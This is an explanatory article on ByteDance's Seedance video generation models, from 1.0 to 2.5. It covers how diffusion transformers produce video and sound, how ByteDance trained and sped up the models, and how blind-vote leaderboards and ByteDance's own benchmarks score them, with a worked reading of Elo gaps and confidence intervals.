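# Seedance 2.5, ByteDance's video generation model

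## How video models make a clip and how people compare them

Seedance 2.5 is a video generation model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It turns text, images, video and audio into short videos with sound. According to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), it can generate up to 30 seconds of video in one run, twice as much as its predecessor, Seedance 2.0, and takes up to 50 reference files at once. Its launch on 31 July 2026 drew attention partly because Seedance 2.0 had been popular. A week after Seedance 2.0 came out, users were still queuing for more than ten hours a day, according to TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了*, and nearly everyone in China's short-drama industry was using it.

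Several ByteDance names come up around the model. The Seed research team develops it. Jimeng is ByteDance's Chinese service for generating images and video, and Dreamina is the international version of Jimeng. Leaderboards put "Dreamina" in front of "Seedance" in the model's name. Doubao is a chatbot for the Chinese market, and CapCut is a video editor. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sells other companies access to the model through an API, an interface that their software can call. BytePlus is Volcano Engine's international arm.

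### From noise to a finished clip

ByteDance discloses little about how its recent models work. The DeepLearning.AI article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the architecture, size and training data of Seedance 2.0 as undisclosed, and ByteDance says only that Seedance 2.5 builds on that architecture. The general method is public, though. *SQuad* (Karnewar, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes modern text-to-video generators as almost universally diffusion transformers, which are neural networks that turn random noise into video step by step and use an operation called attention to relate parts of the clip to one another. Wan, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because researchers can download it and publish figures for it.

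A diffusion transformer works on compressed video rather than pixels. A network called the encoder compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, and a matching decoder turns such a grid back into frames. Engineers train these two networks first, to reproduce videos after compression. *Not All Tokens Need 40 Steps* (2026) reports that Wan's encoder produces one slice for the first frame and one for every four frames after it, and shrinks height and width by a factor of eight. An 81-frame clip at 480 by 832 pixels, which lasts five seconds at 16 frames a second, therefore becomes 21 slices of 60 by 104 cells. The transformer then groups the cells into two-by-two blocks, each of which becomes one token. This gives 30 × 52 = 1,560 tokens per slice and 32,760 in the whole clip. Each token represents a small patch of the picture over a short stretch of time.

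Training mixes compressed real videos with noise. Write z₀ for the compressed clip, ε for a grid of random numbers of the same size, and σ for a noise level between 0 and 1. The mixture is

z_σ = (1 − σ) z₀ + σ ε

so σ = 0 gives the clean clip and σ = 1 gives pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and a text that describes the clip, and has to predict ε − z₀, the direction that leads from the clip to the noise. Training adjusts the network until the squared error of this prediction is small.

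To make a new clip, the program follows the same path backwards. It fills the grid with fresh noise, runs the network to get a predicted direction v, and moves a small distance the opposite way:

z_(σ−Δσ) = z_σ − Δσ · v

It repeats this until σ reaches zero, and the decoder then turns the clean grid into frames. Every step updates all the slices together, so the last second of the clip takes shape at the same time as the first. Using more, smaller steps follows the path more closely but requires more computation, as *Anchored Video Generation* (2025) explains.

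The prompt steers this process in two ways. The 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 consists of 30 identical blocks, and in each block the video tokens first exchange information among themselves and then draw on the words of the prompt. (Some other models join the words and the video tokens into one long sequence, the arrangement in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025).) The second way works from outside the network. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

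v = v_empty + ω (v_prompt − v_empty)

When ω is above 1, the clip follows the prompt more closely than it would with the plain prediction, but generating it takes twice as much computing. Wan 2.2 takes 50 steps by default, so it runs the network 100 times for one clip. Karnewar and colleagues trained a faster copy that needs only six runs.

Video takes so much computation because of its length. Attention in its standard form compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of tokens. The five-second clip above has 32,760 tokens and about 1.07 billion pairs. A ten-second clip at the same settings has 63,960 tokens and about 4.09 billion pairs, nearly four times as many. The work in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to length, but attention accounts for most of the computation at this scale. Karnewar and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that,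 on current hardware, diffusion transformers make only a few seconds of video in a single pass. Developers make longer videos by chaining short clips, each of which starts from the one before, but these chains drift and lose coherence as they grow.

A 30-second clip made in a single pass is long by that standard. It is hard to tell how much more computation the extra length takes, because ByteDance has called the architecture of Seedance 2.0 "sparse", which may mean that it skips some of this computation, but has not given details.

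### What the user supplies, and where the sound comes from

In text-to-video, the user supplies only text, while in image-to-video the user also supplies a picture, which becomes the first frame. *SCOPE* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the encoded picture replaces the noise in the first slice of the grid and errors are counted during training only in the later slices. The network therefore learns to continue from a frame it cannot change.

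Reference-to-video is looser. The user supplies a set of files and explains in the prompt what each one is for. In one of ByteDance's examples, a classical concert, one image sets the hall, another the lead singer, and others the instruments, the choir and the audience seating. None of these images has to appear as a frame, but the singer should look like the one in the picture wherever the camera is. Video and audio files can likewise set a movement or a voice. ByteDance also counts editing, which changes something in an existing clip, and extension, which continues one, as reference-to-video, because the existing clip is the reference. Extension is a form of chaining, so drift is a greater risk than in a single pass.

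Native audio is sound that the model generates together with the picture. The older method is to make a silent clip and add a soundtrack with a second tool, which has to match speech to lips and footsteps to feet. Seedance 2.0 produced stereo dialogue and sound effects along with the video, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, and Seedance 2.5 keeps that approach.

### Who votes

The best-known rankings of video models are blind-vote leaderboards. A person watches two clips made by different models from the same prompt and picks the better one without knowing which models made them. Arena and Artificial Analysis run the main leaderboards, which differ most in who votes.

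Arena, formerly LMArena, compares video models by public vote. Anyone with an account can enter a text prompt, with or without an image, and two randomly chosen models each make a clip. The user watches both clips and votes before the models' names appear. Votes cast after the names appear do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. As of March 2026, each user was allowed two generations a day, and clips typically ran for five to eight seconds (Arena, 2026). Some models on the site do not produce sound, so a silent clip can be compared with one that has dialogue and music.

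Arena lists a model on its leaderboard only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Developers can enter unreleased models under a code name. If they later release such a model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The 17 August 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists Seedance 2.5 as "dreamina-seedance-2.5-720p", so Arena's voters judge the model at 720p, a fairly modest resolution.

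Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, bases its ratings only on votes from evaluators it has screened, though the public can also vote on its site. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a much more controlled procedure than Arena's. For text-to-video with sound, the company has 1,000 prompts, spread evenly over ten kinds of use, such as advertising and animation, and ten abilities, such as physics and lip sync. Every model makes a ten-second clip at 1080p, or the nearest setting it supports. The company evens out the loudness so that no model wins by being louder, and asks evaluators to wear headphones. Evaluators cannot vote until each clip has played for eight seconds. About one pair in five is a check with a clear right answer, and if an evaluator fails these checks, the company discards all their votes from that session. The company keeps separate leaderboards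 for clips with sound and silent clips.

Arena's users choose the prompts, which makes them realistic, but their votes may depend more on whether a clip has sound than on how good the picture is. Artificial Analysis avoids that problem, but its results depend on prompts the company chose, many of them deliberately hard. Neither covers much of what is new in Seedance 2.5. Clips of ten seconds or less cannot show whether a model can keep a story coherent for 30 seconds. Both rank models on text-to-video, image-to-video and editing, but neither has a leaderboard for reference-to-video.

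### What a score means

Both organisations convert votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a single number, chosen so that the differences between the numbers fit all the votes as well as possible. The usual scale is that of the Elo rating in chess. If one model's score is d points above another's, the share of votes it should win against that other model is

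expected preference = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 80 points above another should win about 61% of the votes, since 10^(−0.2) is about 0.631 and 1/1.631 is about 0.61. For a gap of 20 points, 10^(−0.05) is about 0.891, which gives the higher-rated model about 53%. Equal scores mean an even split, and a 400-point gap means about 91%. Differences that look large on a leaderboard can therefore be small in practice. With a 20-point gap, for example, about 47 viewers in 100 should still prefer the lower-rated model.

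Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Artificial Analysis fixes the score of one model, Kling 3.0 from the Chinese company Kuaishou, at 1000 on its text-to-video boards and scores the others relative to it. Scores from different boards cannot be compared, because the voters, prompts and competing models differ.

A score is also an estimate from a limited number of votes. If 1,000 people choose between two equally good models, chance alone will often move the result up to three percentage points away from 50%. That is about 22 Elo points, as large as the 20-point gap above. Collecting four times as many votes would only halve the error.

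Leaderboards show a confidence interval, usually 95%, beside each score. If evaluators repeated the whole vote many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the score that unlimited voting would give. The interval accounts only for random variation in the votes, not for an odd choice of prompts or an unusual group of voters. Artificial Analysis warns that its intervals may be slightly too narrow because it treats each vote as independent, even when one person cast many votes.

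When two intervals overlap, the order of the two models is uncertain. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* board from late October 2026, MiniMax H3 stood first with 1140 points and an interval from 1124 to 1156, while Wan 3.0 stood fifth with 1127 points and an interval from 1111 to 1143. Wan 3.0's true score could easily be the higher of the two, and even at face value the 13-point gap means a 52 to 48 split. The intervals of the first seven models, including Seedance 2.5, all overlapped. The eighth model, FLUX 3, had an interval from 1070 to 1102, entirely below the other seven, so its lower place was fairly certain.

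Checking whether two intervals overlap is a cautious way to test whether the scores differ. If two independent scores each have a margin of 16 points, the margin on their difference is about 23 points. A gap of 25 points would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, even though the intervals would overlap.

Arena and Artificial Analysis both print a range of possible ranks next to each model's position. Arena calculates a model's worst possible rank by assuming that its score is at the bottom of its interval and every rival's is at the top. By that rule, MiniMax H3 could have ranked anywhere from first to seventh on the October board. Artificial Analysis printed a range of first to sixth.

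## June to December 2025: Seedance 1.0 and 1.5 pro

ByteDance released the first Seedance model, Seedance 1.0, in June 2025. It made silent clips at up to 1080p from text or a starting image. Seedance 1.5 pro followed on 16 December 2025 and added native audio. ByteDance published a technical report on each model, and most of what outsiders know about how Seedance models work comes from these two reports. *Seedance 1.0* (Gao, Guo et al., 2025) describes the data, the network and each stage of training, but omits the size of the model and the amount of training video. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (Heyi Chen, Siyan Chen et al., 2025) covers the design much more briefly and is mostly about evaluation.

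### From raw video to captioned clips

A video model learns from clips paired with descriptions. Gao and colleagues collected raw videos from public and licensed sources and processed them automatically. Software detected cuts from sudden changes between frames and divided long videos into clips of at most 12 seconds, each with one or more shots. Another program cropped out logos, watermarks and subtitles while keeping as much of the main picture as possible. Classifiers discarded blurry, shaky or nearly motionless clips, along with violent and pornographic ones. To remove near-duplicates, the team grouped clips with similar content and kept only the best in each group. They also balanced the range of subjects by using fewer clips of common ones and looking for more clips of rare ones.

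ByteDance Seed trained a model to write detailed captions because such captions are hard to find, according to its *Tech Report of Seedance 1.0 Is Now Publicly Available* (2025). The team started from Tarsier2, a model that describes videos, and trained its language part on human annotations in Chinese and English. The captions cover what changes in a clip, such as actions and camera movements, and what stays the same, such as a character's appearance.

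Users rarely write prompts in that style, so Seedance 1.0 includes a second language model, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which rewrites each prompt as a long caption before passing it to the video model. After its first round of training, this rewriter sometimes changed the meaning of a prompt, so ByteDance trained it further on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites. This training used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the correct version more likely relative to the incorrect one. When a Seedance 1.0 clip doesn't match its prompt, the cause may be the rewriter rather than the video model.

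### Attention within and across frames

Like Wan, Seedance 1.0 works on compressed video. Each token is 48 numbers that represent a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. In the original video, that patch has 16 × 16 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the encoder shrinks the data 64-fold.

Take a five-second clip at 480 by 832 pixels and 24 frames a second. It becomes 31 slices of 1,560 tokens, or 48,360 tokens in all, and standard attention would compare about 2.34 billion pairs in every layer. Seedance 1.0 avoids this by using two cheaper kinds of layer:

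- A spatial layer compares each token only with the others in its own slice. That makes 31 × 1,560², or about 75 million pairs, one thirty-first of the full number.
- A temporal layer divides every slice into windows and compares the tokens in one window with those in the same window of all the other slices. Gao and colleagues do not give the window size. With 12 windows to a slice, for example, there would be about 195 million pairs.

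The drawback of this saving is that no single temporal layer can connect the start and end of a movement that crosses several windows, such as a ball flying from the left edge of the picture to the right. The spatial layers have to carry that information from window to window. The prompt also enters only through the spatial layers, where its tokens join the video tokens in one sequence but have their own weights. This arrangement, known as MMDiT, comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.

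This network, the base model, makes video only at 480p. A second diffusion transformer, the refiner, upscales its output to 720p or 1080p. ByteDance started the refiner as a copy of the base model and trained it to generate a sharp clip from noise, using an enlarged version of the low-resolution clip as a guide. The base model determines what happens in the clip, and the refiner mostly adds texture and detail.

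### One network for text, images and several shots

Seedance 1.0 uses the same network for text-to-video and image-to-video. The network receives the noisy grid, a second grid that contains any frames the user has supplied and zeros everywhere else, and a mask that marks which frames are real. The second grid is all zeros for text-to-video and has the user's picture in the first position for image-to-video. The network therefore receives the picture and the noise side by side, whereas the method described earlier replaces the noise in the first slice with the picture.

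The tasks differ only in the contents of the second grid, so ByteDance could mix them freely during training. Image-to-video made up 20% of the first long stage (pre-training) and 40% of the next. In that later stage, the team also used short captions that described only the movement, since the first frame already shows what everything looks like.

The same network can also produce several shots in one clip. For training clips with cuts, ByteDance wrote a separate caption for each shot and arranged the captions and shots in order in one sequence. Attention by itself ignores order, so transformers need a code for each token's position. In Seedance 1.0, the code for a video token has three parts (time, height and width), and the words of the captions have positions in the same sequence. The network can therefore learn which caption belongs to which shot. It also generates all the shots together,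 so a character can have the same face and clothes in the third shot as in the first.

ByteDance Seed wrote at the time that a ten-second clip could contain two or three shot changes. In one of its examples, a detective enters a dim room, inspects the clues and picks one up, and then the view shifts to show him thinking.

### Training on human preferences

Pre-training began with small still images, which take little compute to process. The team then added clips of 3 to 12 seconds at 12 frames a second, raised the resolution, and finally moved to 24 frames a second. Longer and sharper videos need more noise to hide their content, so the team shifted training towards higher noise levels for them.

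The next two stages used less data of higher quality. First the team continued training on clips that scored well for looks and movement. It then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on different parts of a hand-picked set of clips and merged the copies into one. These clips had manually checked captions and covered several hundred categories of style and motion.

The model still had to learn which of two plausible clips people would rather watch. ByteDance asked annotators to pick the best and worst clips on one quality at a time, such as motion, provided the best clip was no worse on the other qualities. The team used these choices to train three reward models, networks that score a clip the way the annotators would. One scores how well the clip fits the prompt and whether bodies and objects keep their shape. Another scores movement, and the third scores beauty from selected still frames.

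The video model then trained to earn higher scores. A full run from noise to clip would be slow to repeat for every adjustment, but the equations from the previous section offer a shortcut. If z_σ is the clip at noise level σ and v is the network's prediction, then

estimated clean clip = z_σ − σ · v

which gives a guess at the finished clip from a single run. The guess is poor when σ is high, so Gao and colleagues used it only at points where the reward models could judge it adequately. The reward models score the guess, and training changes the network in whatever direction raises the combined score.

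Gao and colleagues report that this worked better than three common alternatives (DPO, PPO and GRPO) but give no figures for the comparison. The report includes curves showing that the reward models' scores rose steadily during training. These are weak evidence of better videos, because a video model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward models and raise its scores without making videos that viewers prefer. The team trained the video model and the reward models in alternating rounds, which should reduce this risk.

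### Forty-one seconds for a five-second clip

ByteDance reduced the number of times the network runs per clip through distillation, which trains a faster "student" copy to reach the original's results in fewer steps. Gao and colleagues combined three versions of it. The first divides the path from noise to clip into segments and trains the student to cross each segment in fewer steps, which alone made generation four times as fast. The second trains the student to match the original's noise predictions. The third uses human preferences to train another network to tell good clips from bad ones, and trains the student to make clips that this network rates as good. This counteracts the visual flaws that appear when a model takes very few steps.

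The rest of the gain came from engineering. A slimmer decoder turned the finished grid into frames twice as fast. ByteDance also stored numbers at lower precision, merged small operations into larger ones and skipped parts of the attention calculation that contribute little. Together these changes made the system more than ten times as fast. It produced a five-second clip at 1080p in 41.4 seconds on an Nvidia L20 chip. ByteDance's own experts rated the distilled model as comparable to the original on prompt following, motion, visual quality and faithfulness to the starting image, though the report does not give their scores.

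### How Seedance 1.0 scored

Seedance 1.0 ranked first on both of Artificial Analysis's video leaderboards, which then used public votes. ByteDance took its snapshot of the rankings on 9 June 2025, according to ByteDance Seed's product page, *Seedance 1.0*. In text-to-video, the model scored 1314 (±12) from 6,337 comparisons, ahead of Google's Veo 3 Preview at 1253. By the Elo formula, that 61-point gap means viewers should prefer Seedance about 59% of the time. In image-to-video, Seedance led Veo 3 by 1365 to 1240, which corresponds to an expected preference rate of about 67%.

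Artificial Analysis muted Veo 3, which could already generate sound, to make the comparison fair to silent models. Voters therefore preferred Seedance based on its visuals alone, and they might have chosen differently with the sound on.

ByteDance also ran its own evaluation, SeedVideoBench 1.0, with 300 prompts for text-to-video and 300 for image-to-video. Film directors helped write the criteria, and experts scored each clip from 1 to 5 on motion, prompt following and visual quality. They also scored image-to-video clips on faithfulness to the input image. In a separate test, they compared clips in pairs and marked each as better, the same or worse. The rivals were Kling 2.1, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1, with OpenAI's Sora added for text-to-video and Runway's Gen-4 for image-to-video.

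ByteDance published the scores as charts, with a written summary that ranked Seedance 1.0, Kling 2.1 and Veo 3 well ahead of the others in text-to-video. ByteDance found that Kling had strong motion but followed prompts less well, while Veo 3 looked realistic but had less convincing motion. In image-to-video, it found that Seedance matched Kling's motion and followed complicated prompts better. Since ByteDance chose the prompts, the criteria and the judges, the public vote is better evidence that Seedance was ahead. All these rivals have since had successors, so the scores are only of historical interest.

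### Two branches, one clip

By late 2025, several rivals could generate sound. Seedance 1.5 pro caught up with a diffusion transformer that has two branches, one for the picture and one for the sound, which exchange information through a "cross-modal joint module". Chen and colleagues say the design builds on MMDiT but do not describe the module's internal structure. *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (Ma, Lang and colleagues, 2026) explains how models of this type usually work.

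The sound first needs a compressed form of its own. Software converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment, and an encoder squeezes this into a single row of tokens. Both branches then remove noise in parallel. Each block works as in Wan, with one further step in which a branch draws on the other:

X ← X + g · Attention(X, Y)

Here X stands for the tokens of one branch and Y for the tokens of the other. The switch g is 1 when the two branches work together and 0 when one works alone, so the same network can also learn from silent videos. Seedance 1.5 pro was trained on tasks with and without sound, but it may not have such a switch. Another common design, closer to MMDiT, puts the picture and sound tokens into one shared attention operation. Ma and colleagues note that this version typically needs training from scratch on around a billion pairs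 of video and sound.

The branches also need a shared time scale, because a second of sound and a second of video produce different numbers of tokens. Ma and colleagues rescale the sound tokens' positions so that sound and video tokens at the same position correspond to the same time. In their own model, each slice of video attends only to sound from about the same moment. If six sound tokens correspond to one slice, the slice can attend to those six and roughly six on either side, for a total of 18.

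This exchange should keep lips and speech in sync. For example, a speaker has to close their lips to say a "b". With dubbing, the video model fixes the mouth movements before any speech exists. When picture and sound form together, the picture branch can show the lips closed when the sound branch places the "b", and either branch can still adjust while the clip is noisy.

The design does not guarantee good timing, though. The network has to learn that the mouth, a small part of the picture, matters for speech and that most of the rest does not. Ma and colleagues examined Ovi, an open model with two branches, and found that background areas of the picture attended mainly to the last sound token, whatever it contained, while background sounds attended to random places in the picture. Increasing the influence of one branch on the other can improve the match between sound and picture, but another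 team had found that this damages the sound.

### Joint generation against sound added afterwards

*T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an outside comparison of 15 systems on 500 detailed prompts. The systems include Seedance 1.5 pro and four pipelines that make a silent video first and add sound with a second model. Some of the researchers work on Kling at Kuaishou, a competitor of ByteDance, so they had no obvious reason to favour Seedance.

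Seedance did not beat all the pipelines on general timing. A program that measures the offset between events and their sounds found an average error of 0.865 for Seedance and 0.794 for the best pipeline, Wan 2.2 with the sound generator Hunyuan-Foley. Adding the sound later can therefore work at least as well for footsteps or a slammed door.

Seedance had the highest score of all 15 systems for how well the sounds matched the content of the picture. It also came first for realistic sound, with 53.8 out of 100, compared with 41.7 for the best pipeline. The realism scores came from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed least with human raters on this measure.

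The four pipelines could not produce speech, so the study cannot show whether joint generation gives better lip-sync than dubbing. The systems also use different components, so Seedance may sound more realistic because ByteDance trained a better sound model, regardless of how the sound and video models are connected. The argument for generating speech jointly is therefore based more on how the method works than on a direct test.

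### Fine-tuning, rewards and speed

After pre-training, Seedance 1.5 pro went through the same stages as Seedance 1.0, but with sound added. ByteDance fine-tuned it on high-quality clips with audio, then trained it using reward models for motion, visual quality and sound. Software changes made this reward training almost three times as fast.

To speed up generation, the team again combined distillation in several stages with lower-precision numbers and work spread across chips. Chen and colleagues report that these methods made the model more than ten times faster than it was without them, "while preserving model performance". They do not give a time in seconds, so it is unclear whether Seedance 1.5 pro was faster or slower than version 1.0, which took 41.4 seconds.

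### How Seedance 1.5 pro moved and followed prompts

ByteDance evaluated Seedance 1.5 pro with a new version of its benchmark, SeedVideoBench 1.5, which added advertising, short dramas and sound. Specialists in film production, cinematography and design rated the visuals from 1 to 5 and compared the sound in pairs. The visual ratings also covered Kling 2.5, Kling 2.6, Veo 3.1 and Seedance 1.0 Pro.

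The new benchmark gave more weight to vividness, meaning expressive movement and camerawork. Chen and colleagues explain that several leading models produced slow motion, which makes a clip look stable but dull. With Seedance 1.5 pro, ByteDance risked less stable clips to get livelier motion. It again published the results as charts, and its written summary says the model leads in following text prompts and is competitive on motion. On launch day, ByteDance Seed acknowledged in *Sound and Vision, All in One Take* (2025) that motion stability still needed work.

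Seedance 1.5 pro did worse in later tests. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on the successor, gives the older model's results on a newer benchmark, SeedVideoBench 2.0. In text-to-video, Seedance 1.5 pro averaged 2.39 out of 5 for motion, the lowest of six models, and only 47% of its clips reached 3 points, the level that ByteDance counts as usable. Its 2.59 for prompt following was about average. Cao and colleagues found it weak at following prompts, as it met 61% of their checklist for the picture, compared with 79% for Wan 2.6. ByteDance had an interest in showing progress between versions, but this outside team reached a similar result on prompts, so the December claim of a lead in prompt following looks too generous.

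### Lip-sync in several languages

Sound was the model's stronger side. At launch it could generate speech in Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Indonesian, as well as Chinese dialects such as Sichuanese and Cantonese. In one ByteDance demonstration, a panda complains in Sichuanese that the bamboo is tough.

ByteDance's experts first compared its sound with that of Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6, Wan 2.5 and OpenAI's Sora 2. According to Chen and colleagues, Seedance matched lips and sound effects to the picture better than Veo 3.1 and Kling 2.6 and spoke clearer Chinese than Veo 3.1. Sora 2's voices were more emotional. Numbers by language appeared only in the April 2026 report. The following are the image-to-video scores from 1 to 5 for how well sound and picture fit together, given by ByteDance's evaluators:

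| Speech | Seedance 1.5 pro | Veo 3.1 | Kling 2.6 | Wan 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.13 | 2.71 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Japanese | 3.13 | 2.57 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Korean | 3.00 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| Indonesian | 3.14 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| Portuguese | 3.13 | 2.86 | 2.38 | 2.13 |
| Spanish | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.29 | 2.20 |
| Chinese conversation | 2.83 | 2.50 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Chinese dialects | 3.00 | 2.45 | 2.25 | 2.15 |

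Seedance leads in every row, but the samples were small. Outside English and Chinese, its scores are all multiples of one-seventh or one-eighth, which suggests each language had only seven or eight clips. Rating one clip a point higher would raise such an average by more than 0.1, so the lead over Veo 3.1 in Spanish means little. The lead across all eight rows is more convincing than any single score. The newer Kling 3.0 did better than Seedance 1.5 pro on Indonesian (3.57) and slightly better on dialects (3.08).

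In text-to-video clips with Chinese dialects or accents, the lips fitted the voice reasonably well, but the voice often did not match the request. These clips scored 3.00 for synchronisation and 1.82 for following the audio instructions. With a starting image, the score for following the instructions was higher, at 2.92.

Automatic measurements from outside ByteDance only partly agree. In the test by Cao and colleagues, Seedance 1.5 pro had the best lip-sync score, 1.56, just ahead of Veo 3.1 with 1.51. *AVGen-Bench* (2026) gives it an average lip-sync error of 3.43 frames, which is lower than Sora 2's 4.50 but well above the best system's error of about 2 frames.

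Conversations between several people were harder, because the model had to move the right mouth for each line. At launch, ByteDance named these conversations and singing as weaknesses. In its later text-to-video test, Chinese dialogue with several speakers scored 2.36 for synchronisation, compared with 3.50 for English speech. Singing and rap did better than ByteDance's warning suggested, scoring 3.29, but the model scored only 2.14 for following instructions about what to sing.

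## February to June 2026: Seedance 2.0 takes the lead

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in early February 2026, less than two months after Seedance 1.5 pro. Chinese users could try it in Doubao and Jimeng, and companies could call it through Volcano Engine. The international release came later, after protests from film studios. Seedance 2.0 accepts text, images, video and audio in one request, while the two earlier models accepted only text and images. It can also edit or extend an existing video.

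### Images, video and audio in one request

According to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), users can combine a written prompt with up to nine images, three videos and three audio files. The prompt refers to each file by a label. In one launch example, the prompt asks for a 15-second film based on four images. @Image 1 is a shooting script with a storyboard, @Image 2 shows the character, @Image 3 the setting and @Image 4 the props. The model has to follow the first image for the order of shots, the framing and the camera movements, and copy what the other three show.

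Clips last from 4 to 15 seconds and have two-channel sound. Users can choose among six aspect ratios, from wide 21:9 to upright 9:16. The native resolutions are 480p and 720p, below the 1080p that Seedance 1.0 reached with its refiner. ByteDance does not mention a refiner for Seedance 2.0.

Users can edit a single character, action or part of the plot. They can also extend a clip by adding footage before its beginning or after its end. In ByteDance's example, the model extends a shot of a man on horseback so that he gallops to a tree, breaks off two blossoms and gives them to a woman on another horse. Users can also combine tasks, for example by replacing the person in a video with someone from a photo.

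### What ByteDance left out

ByteDance published its report on the model, *Seedance 2.0*, in April 2026. The report is almost entirely about evaluation and has no section on the network, the training data or the training methods. Both earlier reports described at least their models' design and training stages. ByteDance describes Seedance 2.0's architecture only as "unified, highly efficient, and large-scale" in the report and "sparse" in the launch post.

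"Sparse" could mean that attention compares only some pairs of tokens, as in Seedance 1.0, or that the network uses only some of its weights for each token. Either would save computation, which is necessary in a model like this. If Seedance 2.0 compresses video as Seedance 1.0 does, a 15-second clip at 720 by 1,280 pixels and 24 frames a second would become 91 slices of 3,600 tokens, or 327,600 tokens. Standard attention would compare about 107 billion pairs in every layer, 46 times as many as for a five-second clip at 480p. A spatial layer like those in Seedance 1.0 would compare about 1.2 billion. Reference files probably add tokens, which would raise all of these totals.

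The term "unified" is just as vague. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance moved from generating picture and sound in parallel streams to generating them jointly in one system. But Seedance 1.5 pro's branches already exchanged information at every stage, so it is unclear how much changed. ByteDance also has not explained how the reference files, the main new feature, enter the network.

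### SeedVideoBench 2.0

The April report does include hundreds of scores. ByteDance developed the test behind them, SeedVideoBench 2.0, with experts from the media industry, and on its product page, *Seedance 2.0*, it describes the results as internal benchmarks. Besides ordinary text-to-video and image-to-video, the test has four groups of tasks:

- Reference tasks, in which the model copies a subject, a movement, a visual effect or a style from a file.
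- Editing tasks, which change the subject, style, scene or sound of a video.
- Extension tasks, forwards and backwards in time.
- Combination tasks, such as replacing the subject of a video with one from an image.

Software measures qualities such as how stable movement is, while experts judge matters of taste in blind reviews. For this version, ByteDance brought in evaluators from advertising and game production and added scores for storytelling, which cover the plot, the look of the film and the camerawork. One fault the evaluators look for is a camera that jumps to the other side of two people talking, so that they seem to swap places.

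Most scores run from 1 to 5. ByteDance turns them into three percentages for each quality: the usability rate is the share of clips that score at least 3, the satisfaction rate the share that score at least 4, and the delight rate the share that score 5. The usability rate matters to anyone who pays by the clip, because an average doesn't show how many clips failed. But each usability rate covers only one quality, so a clip with usable motion can still show the wrong thing.

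ByteDance ran a separate study in which evaluators tried to tell Seedance 2.0's clips from real footage. It used the results to adjust the look of the model's videos but published no figures from the study.

### A wide lead in text-to-video

Seedance 2.0 had the highest average for all six qualities in text-to-video:

| Quality (1 to 5) | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | Seedance 1.5 pro |
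|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 | 2.39 |
| Following the prompt (picture) | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Visual beauty | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.19 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 2.88 |
| Match of sound and picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 | 2.91 |
| Following the prompt (sound) | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.24 | 2.69 |

Motion improved most, with usable motion in 97.55% of Seedance 2.0's clips, about twice Seedance 1.5 pro's share. Kling 3.0's share was 82.82%. The gap between Seedance 2.0 and Kling was wider at the next level up, with 67% of Seedance 2.0's clips scoring at least 4 for motion, compared with 28% of Kling's.

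The percentages are consistent with 326 clips for each of these two models. With that many clips, chance could produce a difference of about 0.1 in the average motion score, so it does not explain the 0.65-point lead. The figures for Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 are consistent with only 315 and 289 clips, and ByteDance does not explain why there are fewer. If those models refused some prompts, their averages come from a slightly different set of prompts.

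Of the three measures, Seedance 2.0 did worst on prompt following, where about 85% of its clips were usable. At most 85% could therefore have been usable on motion, prompt following and beauty together, and the three separate rates put the minimum at 79%. The same calculation for Kling 3.0 gives a range of 33% to 59%. ByteDance could have published the exact share, which would be more useful to a buyer than any of the separate rates.

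Results by subject are less reliable, since many of the 30 visual categories seem to have had only seven or 14 prompts, but the larger changes are still informative. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.46 for the motion of objects that react to a force, up from 1.69 for Seedance 1.5 pro. The prompt-following score for creative lettering, which the older model usually got wrong, rose from 1.86 to 3.43. Sora 2 Pro still scored higher than Seedance 2.0 for following abstract prompts (4.17 against 3.86) and requests about composition (3.50 against 3.13).

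The new model also did better at the kinds of speech and song that Seedance 1.5 pro had handled poorly. Its score for matching sound to picture in Chinese dialogue with several speakers rose by about 1.5 points to 3.86, and its score for following instructions about what to sing rose by a similar amount to 3.71. For speech in Chinese dialects, its instruction-following score improved to 2.91, an average still just short of usable. ByteDance still lists lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers among the model's faults.

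Seedance 2.0's lead was smaller when the models were given a starting image. It scored 3.35 for motion and Kling 3.0 scored 2.80, but the two were almost level at keeping the image's contents intact, with usable results in 91.37% of Seedance's clips and 90.55% of Kling's. Every model struggled with ambitious camera movements, for which Seedance and Kling tied for the best motion score at just 2.71.

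### Copying from reference files

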